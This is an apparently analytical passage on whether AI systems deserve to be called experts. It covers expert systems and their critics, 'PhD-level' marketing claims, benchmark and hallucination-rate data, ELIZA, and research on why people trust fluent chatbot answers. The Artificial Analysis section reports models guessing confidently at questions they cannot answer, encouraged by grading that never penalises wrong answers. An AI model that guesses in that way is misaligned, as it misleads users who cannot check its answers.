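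Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had started his own company, was harsher. In *Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991), he recalls that the real skill in building an expert system lay in finding out what a specialist knew and representing it well. That answer would not impress investors, who wanted to know which part of the product was the AI, so the industry pointed to the inference engine. Schank calls the label "both misleading and irrelevant", since the engines were fairly simple software that tested whether the rules led to any conclusions. The garage example supports his point, because a programmer could write its inference engine in an afternoon, and all its information about cars is in the three rules. "Inference engine" was a wishful mnemonic that companies used to sell their products.

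Investors also wanted something they could sell 100,000 times, rather than a program built for one customer's problem. So they had companies build *shells*, which packaged an inference engine with tools for writing rules but contained no expert knowledge. Schank thinks few people could build anything complex with a shell, because the hard part was knowing what to put in it.

Schank also objected that experts learn from every case, while a fixed set of rules does not. This is true of the program itself, but less true of the program together with the people who maintained it. Digital had staff who sorted XCON's errors by cause and were responsible for fixing each kind, so the system did improve with experience.

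Terry Winograd's objection would apply even to a perfectly maintained system. Winograd had written SHRDLU, a celebrated early program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks, and later became a critic of the field. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that calling a program an expert misleads people in the same way as calling it intelligent. We expect a human expert not only to solve a properly stated problem but also to place it in a wider context. In a later essay, *Thinking machines*, Winograd likened the intelligence that AI had achieved to bureaucracy. The driver with the corroded cable is in the same position as an applicant whose circumstances don't fit any box on the form.

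### What passing an exam shows

Winograd and three others debated the limits of these programs at the main international AI conference, on the panel *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* (Winograd, Davis and colleagues, 1985). Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that when a person passes an exam, we infer that they can do much that was not on it, and he asked why we should infer the same about a program. His question applies just as well to chatbots.

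Yu and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, had eight specialists judge treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who or what had chosen them. The judges found 65 percent of Mycin's choices acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five faculty specialists. Mycin therefore did at least as well as the faculty specialists on those ten cases. But it dealt only with infections, so it would have missed a broken leg that any of the five would have noticed.

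The inference from an exam to wider ability has several premises, which people rarely state because they nearly always hold for human candidates.

One assumption behind an exam score is that the candidate has not seen the questions. Invigilators ensure this for human candidates, but a language model's training text may include old exam papers, discussions of them, or close copies of the questions. A high score on a published exam is therefore weaker evidence of expertise than the same score on questions written after training. It is still some evidence, since human candidates also practise on old papers.

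We also assume that whatever produced the right answers will work on other questions. A law student must have learned some law to answer well, because she cannot memorise a reply to every possible question, but a program might answer the questions it is given without having learned any. Schank reports that SHRDLU worked on 31 examples, and that some people nonetheless claimed it had solved the problem of understanding language. Anyone could have written a program in a day that matched the same 31 sentences to 31 responses. Schank says an AI researcher has to ask how the program produced its responses to know whether it would work on other sentences.

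But Schank's own history shows how unreliable such judgments are. In 1974 he dismissed a colleague's speech program, which compared each sound with stored examples of ten spoken numbers, because he thought the method would never extend to all of English. By 1991 he admitted that someone might well extend it by storing every English word. Language models can likewise do much more than many people expected of next-token prediction. Their success across many unrelated tests is better evidence that their methods generalise than Mycin's ten cases were, because no one could have written a separate set of rules for each test.

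Exams also leave out some abilities because every candidate has them. No bar examiner checks whether candidates can remember what a client told them that morning, or notice that a page of the contract is missing. Expert systems did worst in this area, and Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to avoid any task that depended heavily on common sense, calling it "a tar pit". Language models do much better here, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that when its o3 model was asked about images that had been removed, it still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time. The figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 9 percent. A person who scored well on the original questions would almost never describe a picture that wasn't there, so nobody would have thought to test for this.

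Finally, we assume that the person doing the job is the one who passed the test. An expert system meets this assumption better than a human does, because it applies the same rules every time. A chatbot's maker may replace the model from one month to the next, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 as a system that automatically chooses between a quick model and a slower, deeper one. A user may never know which model produced an answer, or whether it was the one with the published score.

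### Two replies to the critics

*Artificial Intelligence: A Hermeneutic Defense* (Gordon, 1992) gives a good reason not to conclude that no program can properly be called an expert. Thomas Gordon, a lawyer and computer scientist, was answering Winograd and Flores, who had argued that a word's meaning always depends on its context. Gordon replied that if that is so, no use of "intelligence" is the only legitimate one, and they could not rule out artificial intelligence by insisting on the human kind. People can still argue about whether using the word in a particular setting has good or bad consequences.

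Gordon compares this with statutes. A legislature writes "reasonable cause" without defining it, and courts work out the meaning one case at a time. He wants people to judge AI systems in the same way, by standards that depend on each system's purpose. A commercial product may be good enough if some group of customers keeps finding it useful. Scientific methods are appropriate for a program meant to test a theory of the mind. When an expert system's decisions affect people's rights, those people should get reasons and be able to challenge the decisions.

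Gordon's argument works for a word whose meaning is open, as "intelligent" was among researchers. But a customer who reads "expert" in an advertisement already has a meaning for it, taken from doctors and mechanics, and will draw the exam inference. By Gordon's own method, that consequence counts against using the word loosely. His market standard is also weak for advice, because people who need an expert often can't tell whether the advice was good. Gordon also thought promoters should answer for their own predictions and claims.

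Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that people deny that machines can think mainly because they know so little about how they themselves think. He answered the common objection that computers only do what their programmers tell them by pointing to the General Problem Solver. He pointed out that a programmer could specify what kinds of things it should try without knowing which would work, so it could solve problems its programmer couldn't. He also saw no basic difference between creative and ordinary thought, and claimed that anyone who can follow a conversation already has most of the mental power of a great thinker.

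If Minsky is right about conversation, a program that lacks common sense is missing most of what a human candidate brings to an exam, even though the exam doesn't test it. He would have agreed that the programs of 1982 lacked common sense. In the same article, he wrote that most people thought AI "much more advanced than it is", and blamed industrial robots and *Star Wars*. His argument defeats the claim that machines can never be experts, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine is one.

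### "PhD-level"

On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk introduced Grok 4, a new version of xAI's chatbot. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), he first called it smarter than almost all graduate students, a few minutes later "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that "better than Ph.D. level". Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that he also claimed it could get perfect SAT scores and near-perfect GRE scores. Americans take the SAT to enter college and the GRE to enter graduate school, so even perfect scores show only that a candidate is ready to begin studying at those levels.

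In the version quoted in PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025), Musk limited the claim to "academic questions" and said that Grok 4 might at times lack common sense and had not yet discovered new physics. These are large exceptions, because people who infer expertise from exam scores assume that the test-taker also has common sense, and universities award doctorates for discovering something new.

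OpenAI made a similar claim a month later. Its announcement of GPT-5 promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" and compared using the model to chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* reports that Sam Altman called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" at the launch. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that he told reporters GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student. Someone with a doctorate can still do what a high-school student can, but a language model may perform at PhD level in chemistry and still fail at something a teenager finds easy.

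In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases" on its internal test of knowledge work in over 40 occupations. This is a much better claim because a reader can ask which tasks were tested, who the experts were, and what went wrong in the other half. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional". That is hard to reconcile with Altman's "anything" unless a medical professional has something that a PhD-level expert in medicine lacks. Perhaps OpenAI meant that a doctor examines the patient and is responsible for the treatment.

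Google says in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Gemini 3 Pro "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning", and cites top exam scores as support, including 37.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Hardly anyone with a doctorate could answer many of the questions outside their own subject, so the score is better than it looks. For the same reason, no score on that exam corresponds to having a PhD.

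Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had rejected his competitors' use of such language only that September. Tangermann reports in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* that he called it "nonsense". Hassabis accepted that current systems had some abilities at that level, but not that they were capable in every area. His company's "PhD-level reasoning" is arguably consistent with this, because it describes one ability rather than all of an expert's abilities, though few customers would notice the difference.

 

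Two announcements from 2026 don't describe their models by academic rank. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 by comparing it with the company's earlier models and citing benchmark results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also leads with test scores, including 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But it also claims that the model handles even the most demanding professional work with unrivalled speed, accuracy and judgment, and a claim about judgment goes well beyond a test score.

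### The record in late 2026

In mathematics, the models have progressed from passing exams to solving open research problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discusses the VP ≠ VNP proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

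Two doubts about exam scores don't apply to these results. No model could have memorised the proofs, because nobody had found them before. Fluent writing could not have hidden a mistake, because both results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A doctorate ordinarily requires an original contribution to a subject, and by that test these results are better evidence than any exam score the companies cited in 2025 to support the term "PhD-level".

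A correct proof is only part of a mathematician's work. In October OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined. The software that checked it, Lean, can verify deductions but can't tell whether a proof credits earlier work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted the proof but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

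Results on paid work are more mixed. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

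That is a sixteenfold improvement in 13 months, and no single freelancer could do so many kinds of project. But a client who used Fable 5.2 for one of them would still get worse work than the professional's more often than not. GPT-6 Astra's result is a useful check on its launch claim, because the model solves 98 percent of a set of research-level mathematics problems but fell short of the professional on about four freelance projects in five.

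The third kind of evidence is how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built a test called AA-Omniscience from 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It built the test because grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards models, and the companies training them, for attempting every question. Many human exams have the same flaw, but guessing does more harm when an adviser does it than when a student does.

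Artificial Analysis measures a model's "hallucination rate": of the questions the model could not answer correctly, the share it guessed at. The firm's November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gives a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

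People easily misread these figures as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. A model with a rate of 4 percent answers about 2 of the other 40 wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered, so about 97 percent of the answers it gives are right. A model with a rate of 59 percent answers about 24 of them wrongly, so only about 72 percent of its answers are right. A user can rely on the first model's answers far more, although both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

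A low rate does not make a model an expert either. On the firm's page *All evaluations*, a very small model has the lowest rate, 1 percent, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The page also shows that the most accurate model can still guess at most of the questions it can't answer. Around the start of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 percent, but an overall score of only 43. That score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so the model must have answered about 24 questions in every 100 wrongly and declined only about 9.

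The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 percent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, it rose to 59 percent in GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who had learned how far to trust one version would have had to relearn this for the next.

### Expert at what

Bobrow and colleagues suggested in 1986 that people stop arguing over what counts as an expert and ask how well a program does on a specific set of tasks. That advice is still useful, and the answer depends on the kind of work.

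The leading models are expert at proving theorems, and users can check the proofs themselves where a proof checker is available. For freelance projects, a seller could truthfully say that Fable 5.2 matches a professional about two times in five. That is valuable to clients who can recognise good work and reject the rest, but risky for those who can't. For factual questions, a truthful claim needs to give figures for both the model's level of knowledge and how often it guesses.

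The claim is harder to judge in law, because the best-known evidence is still an exam. ChatGPT's bar score is evidence that it can answer bar exam questions as well as people who qualify, but not that it will notice when a client has already signed away her legal claim, or tell her so when she would rather hear something else. American regulators asked the seller of a "robot lawyer" whether it had tested its product against actual lawyers.

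Human experts are narrow too, and people trust them partly because they recognize when a problem is beyond them. Bobrow and colleagues mention that doctors refer a patient to another specialist when they reach the limits of their own knowledge. In the garage program, a fourth rule could similarly tell the driver to have someone check the cables before buying a battery. Nobody can write such a rule in advance for every subject a language model might be asked about, so its maker has to train it to recognize its limits and refer people elsewhere, and then measure how reliably it does so. A buyer should ask for that measurement along with the exam scores.

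## Why people respond to a program as if it understood them

Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that held typed conversations in English. He named it ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, who learns to speak with an upper-class accent in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*. ELIZA contained almost no information about the world, yet some of its users behaved as if it understood them. The sociologist Sherry Turkle later popularised the term *ELIZA effect* for reading more understanding into a program's words than the program has.

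### One sentence through ELIZA

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) works through an example in which a user types "You are very helpful". The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords, which includes "you". The longest list he had tried held about 50 keywords. During the same scan, the program swaps the first and second person, so the sentence becomes "I are very helpful". The bad grammar doesn't matter, because the user never sees this version.

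Each keyword has its own list of patterns, which the program tries in order. The first pattern for "you" requires the words "I remind you of", which aren't there. The second requires "I are", with anything or nothing on either side. This one matches, so the program splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". The first of the pattern's several reply templates is "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth part, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time a sentence fits this pattern, ELIZA uses the next template, "Does it please you to believe I am", so the user doesn't keep seeing the same question.

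ELIZA copies the words "very helpful" into its reply without interpreting them. If the user had typed "You are very purple", the program would have produced "What makes you think I am very purple?" The reply seems to be about the compliment only because the user wrote it and knows what it means.

Some of ELIZA's apparent understanding came from Weizenbaum. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but he ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have someone particular in mind. ELIZA can therefore respond with a good question, "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum acknowledged that his rules contained hypotheses of this kind about the world, but he had worked them out before the conversation began.

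The most impressive reply in his published sample conversation is a reworded copy of something the user typed earlier. She mentions early on that "my boyfriend made me come here", later says that her father is afraid of everybody, and then types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA stores reworded copies of some sentences containing "my", and can print one when it finds no keyword. "Bullies" is not a keyword, so the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The reply reads as if a therapist had connected the father, the bullies and the boyfriend.

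Weizenbaum had written these rules to imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, who often reflects patients' words back to them. He chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. A travel agent who said the same thing would sound ignorant. Weizenbaum stressed that it is the speaker who makes this assumption and then defends it by crediting the other party with knowledge, insight and reasoning.

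Weizenbaum's test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it had been told, not whether it could keep a conversation going. If a user said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, for example, an improved program should infer that he might be widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not do this, but today's language models usually can, so ELIZA doesn't show that their users supply all the understanding themselves. It does show that people can feel understood by a program that understands nothing, which makes the feeling poor evidence of whether any program understands them.

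### What Weizenbaum saw

According to IEEE Spectrum, Weizenbaum invited students and colleagues to his office and watched them use ELIZA. Many confided in it about their lives and relationships, and still felt close to it after he explained how it worked. He was most troubled when his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, insisted that he leave the room so she could use it in private.

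Weizenbaum had expected an explanation to end the illusion, and his 1966 paper opens with the idea that a program loses its magic once its workings are described plainly enough. He was still fairly relaxed a year later in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), arguing that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely. But in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He blamed a society in which people felt like cogs in an uncaring machine and were so desperate for connection that they set their judgment aside.

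That is a large conclusion to draw from a few people in an office. The 1966 paper proposes experiments on what users believe but doesn't report any. It mentions only that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Those subjects may have thought a person was typing in another room, which is a different mistake from the one in the secretary's story because it doesn't require being wrong about what computers can do.

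Researchers found the program's original code in the university's archives in 2021, and in December 2024 a group got it running and reproduced the published conversations almost exactly. The users' reactions can't be checked this way, and most of what we know about them comes from Weizenbaum's own account.

People usually conclude more from the secretary's story than it supports. The story comes from Weizenbaum, not from her, and it has changed in the retelling. In one version she is outraged to learn that he can read the logs. In either version, she wanted privacy from her employer, but people who keep diaries also want privacy, without thinking that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam said in a 2019 interview that the story had always sounded "soaked in arrogance" to her. She thought her father had treated it as evidence of the woman's stupidity and missed her need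 for somewhere to put her feelings.

Other observers thought that users knew the program did not understand them. Turkle, in *Computer as Rorschach* (1980), wrote that most of those with early access to ELIZA understood its limitations and still confided in it. Students told her they felt "let down" once they could predict its replies, and then lost interest. She later described users who tried to preserve the illusion by avoiding questions likely to produce nonsense. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, thinks the illusion breaks easily and that longer conversations turn into play. Some users try to make the program say something ridiculous, while others help it stay coherent, much as an audience goes along with a story.

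These accounts fit the students better than Weizenbaum's talk of delusion does, though the students had some reason to tell an interviewer that they were never fooled. Other people may still have been fooled. A person who is lonely or upset may start out playing, and it may then become less clear whether they still are.

Turkle also argued that ignorance is not the only reason people describe computers in human terms. A driver who says that a car "wants" to veer left can usually restate this in mechanical terms, but it is much harder to do so when a chess program "decides" to move its queen. An engineer can truthfully say that the computer only adds numbers, but this doesn't explain the move. Turkle compared it to saying that Picasso created *Guernica* by painting. If she is right, teaching people how a program works will not stop them from talking about it as if it had a mind.

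Such talk can also be convenient. Turkle describes an airline clerk who told angry customers "Our computer fouled up" when she couldn't honour their reservations. Blaming the computer as if it had acted on its own let her avoid accusing a colleague or questioning the airline's policies, and she could do it without thinking that the computer understood anything.

### Are people polite to computers?

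Reeves and Nass (1996) offered a more general explanation. They wrote that if one of them phoned to ask how you liked their book, you would probably be polite, but you might be less positive if someone else called. They claimed that people treat computers the same way. Their claim is part of the theory that *computers are social actors*, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give social cues. Nass later suggested that these cues include using language, responding to what the user does, and filling a role that people usually fill, such as teacher. A product name like "assistant" suggests such a role before the user types anything.

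Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation for why people respond socially to machines. For nearly all of human history, only living things behaved socially, so people never developed a separate way of responding to machines that do. Reeves and Nass distinguished this reaction from anthropomorphism, which they saw as a conscious belief that takes effort to sustain. They claimed that the social reaction occurs in everyone, whatever their age or knowledge of computers.

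*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment on politeness first published in 1994. Stanford students who used computers every day each worked alone with one that was supposed to tutor them. It displayed 20 facts about American life and then gave them a 12-question test. Regardless of their answers, every student saw the same eight marked correct, along with messages praising the computer's performance as a tutor. The students then rated the session on 21 items, such as competence, friendliness and fairness.

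After a computer tutored them, one group of students rated it on that same computer, and another group rated it on an identical computer in the next room. The first group gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5. Its answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The result is hard to attribute to human-like design, because the researchers had avoided faces, voices and names, and the on-screen text used "this computer" and never "I". But each group had only about ten students.

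Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Judging from the published statistics, the original difference was about one and a half standard deviations. A study of this size would almost certainly have found an effect that large, but it could have missed a small one.

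Heyselaar thinks the effect was real in the 1990s but has worn off, because people respond socially to a machine only while it is new to them. That would contradict the claim that the response is automatic and universal. She cites studies that found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. But few people had much experience of chatbots in 2003. If a chatbot counted as old then and a robot as new in 2016, it is not clear what result would count against the theory.

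There are at least two other explanations. The original study may have overestimated the effect, as small studies that find an effect often do. Or, as Heyselaar suggests, people in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite on both. That would explain why her two averages of 5.7 are close to the polite group's 5.6 in the original study. But Dutch and American students may use a rating scale differently, so the match could be a coincidence.

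*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's result but expects the theory to hold for chatbots, partly because they are still emerging. That reason is getting weaker as more people use chatbots. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65 percent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. A better reason, also given in the perspective-taking paper, is that chatbots provide much richer social cues than desktop computers did. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated most of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style still increased people's sense of being in contact with someone, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment.

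### When people know it is a machine

Several experiments have found that people behave differently when they think they are dealing with a person, which shouldn't matter much if they respond to social cues automatically. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had participants hold a structured text conversation with a computer program, and told some of them that their partner was a person. Those who believed this did more to establish a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people being interviewed tried harder to please or appease the interviewer when they thought it was human.

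Kleinert et al. (2026) report the same pattern with a language model in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. In emotional conversations, the model's replies made people feel closer to their partner than human-written replies did, but only when the researchers had labelled the partner as human. The cues in the text were enough to create closeness, but knowing that they came from a machine weakened the effect, which a purely automatic response would not explain.

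People respond socially to chatbots to some degree, and how much depends on what they think they are talking to and what they want from it. This weaker version of the theory fits the evidence better than the strong version, which wrongly holds that people treat computers just as they treat each other.

### What people say they believe

Surveys differ widely on how many people think chatbots have minds. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites two in which most participants attributed consciousness to ChatGPT. In one, published by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in 2024, that majority consists of everyone who gave ChatGPT more than the lowest possible rating for having experiences, including anyone who thought it very unlikely but not impossible. In a 2023 national survey that asked more directly, only about one in five American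 adults said that some existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have feelings.

That survey comes from the Sentience Institute, a think tank that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. It found that Americans saw more mind in existing AI in 2023 than in 2021, before ChatGPT, including more capacity to think analytically. They may simply have noticed that the systems had improved. Whether a program feels anything is also a separate question from whether it can analyse a contract, and has little to do with expertise.

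The newest results suggest that the public has become less sympathetic to AI. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that 63 percent of Americans now agree that AI deserves respect, down from about 75 percent in 2021. Almost 70 percent agreed that most people important to them think robots and AIs cannot have feelings. This second question measures what respondents think is normal to believe, which may differ from what they believe themselves.

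It isn't clear how using chatbots changes these beliefs. Gault writes that the more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it, but the article's figures compare different years, not heavy users with light ones. Much else changed between 2021 and 2026, including worries about jobs. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used ChatGPT more often were more inclined to attribute experience to it. Using it may have made them more inclined to do so, or people who already saw a mind in the program may have enjoyed it more and used it more often.

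### What people do

*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of relationships with ChatGPT and with Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, found that people can become deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it has real human qualities. The attachment and the denial are consistent if, as Turkle thought of ELIZA's users, people can enjoy a relationship without believing everything it seems to imply. So neither a survey answer nor a person's behaviour is enough to show what the person believes.

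Peters lists ten attitudes that someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" might hold, ranging from pretence to delusion. Someone may say it because it seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to an online community. A Replika user may imagine that the chatbot is conscious, as people do with cartoon characters. Another person may accept the claim as a precaution, reasoning that mistreating a conscious being would be worse than being kind to a program. Others believe it, but differ in how willing they are to change their minds.

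The list also includes companies, under what Peters calls strategic pretence. Replika's makers advertise it as an "empathetic friend", while a help page states that it is not a sentient being. A customer who sees only the advertisement is told that Replika can empathise but misses the denial, which the company can cite if anyone complains. Peters can't know what the company's staff privately think, but anyone can compare the two statements.

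Conversely, a user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. Peters points out that studies of consciousness attribution have relied entirely on self-reports, so they would miss this mismatch.

How people behave toward a chatbot does not reliably show what they believe about it. Someone who types "please" may be responding to it as a person, but people can also be polite to a program without believing it has feelings. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* reports that polite requests can get better results, since the model learned from text in which politeness and helpful answers often went together. Turkle, asked about the habit, called it "a sign of respect" toward oneself, not toward the machine.

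According to Peters, a better sign of belief is whether people use an idea as a premise when they reason and make decisions, and how firmly they hold to it against contrary evidence. Someone who says that ChatGPT understands her contract but pays a lawyer to read it before she signs isn't relying much on that understanding. Dela Torre, in the Chicago case, called ChatGPT a tool but acted on its answer rather than her lawyer's.

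## Why people accept a system's answers as expert advice

People trust a pocket calculator without thinking it has a mind. Similarly, someone who no longer believes that a chatbot understands them may still treat its answers as expert advice. Users often can't check those answers, so they have to rely on other clues, such as what they believe about machines in general, how well the answer reads, how confident it sounds, and whether earlier answers turned out to be right.

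### The belief that machines are objective

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could change their guess. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the number, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 people's guesses.

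The researchers calculated the weight each participant gave the advice by dividing how far they moved toward it by the distance between their first guess and the advice. For example, someone who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163, and changed their guess to 153 gave the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, participants gave a weight of 0.45 to advice from "an algorithm" and 0.30 to advice from people.

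Since the number was the same, the description must have made the difference. Participants may have thought an algorithm was more objective, or assumed that it had calculated more carefully. Logg and colleagues also mention a 1998 experiment on logic problems, in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system", a label that investors liked in the 1980s, than when they thought it came from a human.

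### Fluent answers

Readers can also find an answer convincing when they don't know that it came from a machine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56 percent of GPT-3's answers as highly accurate and the rest as less accurate.

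In one experiment, 96 people without medical training each read ten answers and rated them without knowing who or what had written them.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the program's less accurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and the small differences in trust could be due to chance. Shekar and colleagues asked another group to guess whether a doctor or a program had written each answer. This group was right about half the time but was fairly confident in its guesses.

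The program's answers were no longer than the doctors' and did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula. But participants said they understood the program's answers better, and the paper's examples suggest why. One doctor's reply, about taping an athlete's fingers, has several misspellings and an unclosed bracket. The study therefore compared clean prose with what looks like hasty typing. It is good evidence that fluency helps persuade people, but weaker evidence that they would prefer GPT-3 to a doctor who had written carefully.

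The "low accuracy" answers may also have been better than that label suggests. An answer fell into that group if three of the physicians said "maybe" to its accuracy and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than dangerous. Participants also only imagined being the patient. The ratings can't show how much of the advice was harmful, though Shekar and colleagues warn that people would follow potentially harmful advice.

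GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than current models. Shekar and colleagues expect their finding to hold for newer models because these can also produce convincing mistakes. That is a reasonable expectation about readers, whose medical knowledge has not improved. But the harm also depends on how often the model is wrong, and a better model will less often mislead a reader who believes every answer.

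People don't always notice what fluent writing leaves out, even when the evidence is in front of them. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people to judge AI translations displayed next to the original text. Some saw a version that a language model had made easy to read, and others saw a version that the researchers had revised to keep more of the original. For simple stories, readers rated the more faithful version higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, the ratings did not reliably differ, although the revised version was again more faithful.

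The stories and the prose differed in style as well as difficulty, so difficulty may not fully explain the result. Still, the result suggests that citing sources won't be enough, because people most want an expert when they can't follow the source themselves.

### The calibration gap

*Calibration* is the match between how confident someone is in answers and how often the answers are right. Suppose a user thinks each of a chatbot's 100 answers has an 80 percent chance of being right, but only 60 are right. Her calibration error is 20 percentage points.

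The language model also computes probabilities, which researchers can use as a measure of its confidence. Suppose it gives 50 of the answers a probability of 90 percent, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a probability of 30 percent, and 15 of those are right. The total is again 60 right answers, but the model's calibration error is zero because each group is right exactly as often as its probability implies. The probabilities showed which answers were doubtful, but the user never saw them. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the user's error and the model's, which here is 20 points.

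The user in this example also can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because she gave them all the same 80 percent confidence. Researchers measure this ability by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. She scores 50 percent, the same as pure guessing, while the model scores about 81 percent.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 participants could judge answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM 2. Participants read a question and the model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 to 78 percent for the models' own probabilities. The researchers found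 no statistically significant advantage for participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions may explain some of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included questions at every level of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Even someone who knew how well a model usually did could have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, since such a wide range should have made that easier.

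### Length and a confident tone

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The shortest kind had about 9 words and gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging whether the answers were correct. They scored 54 percent with the long explanations and 57 percent with no explanation.

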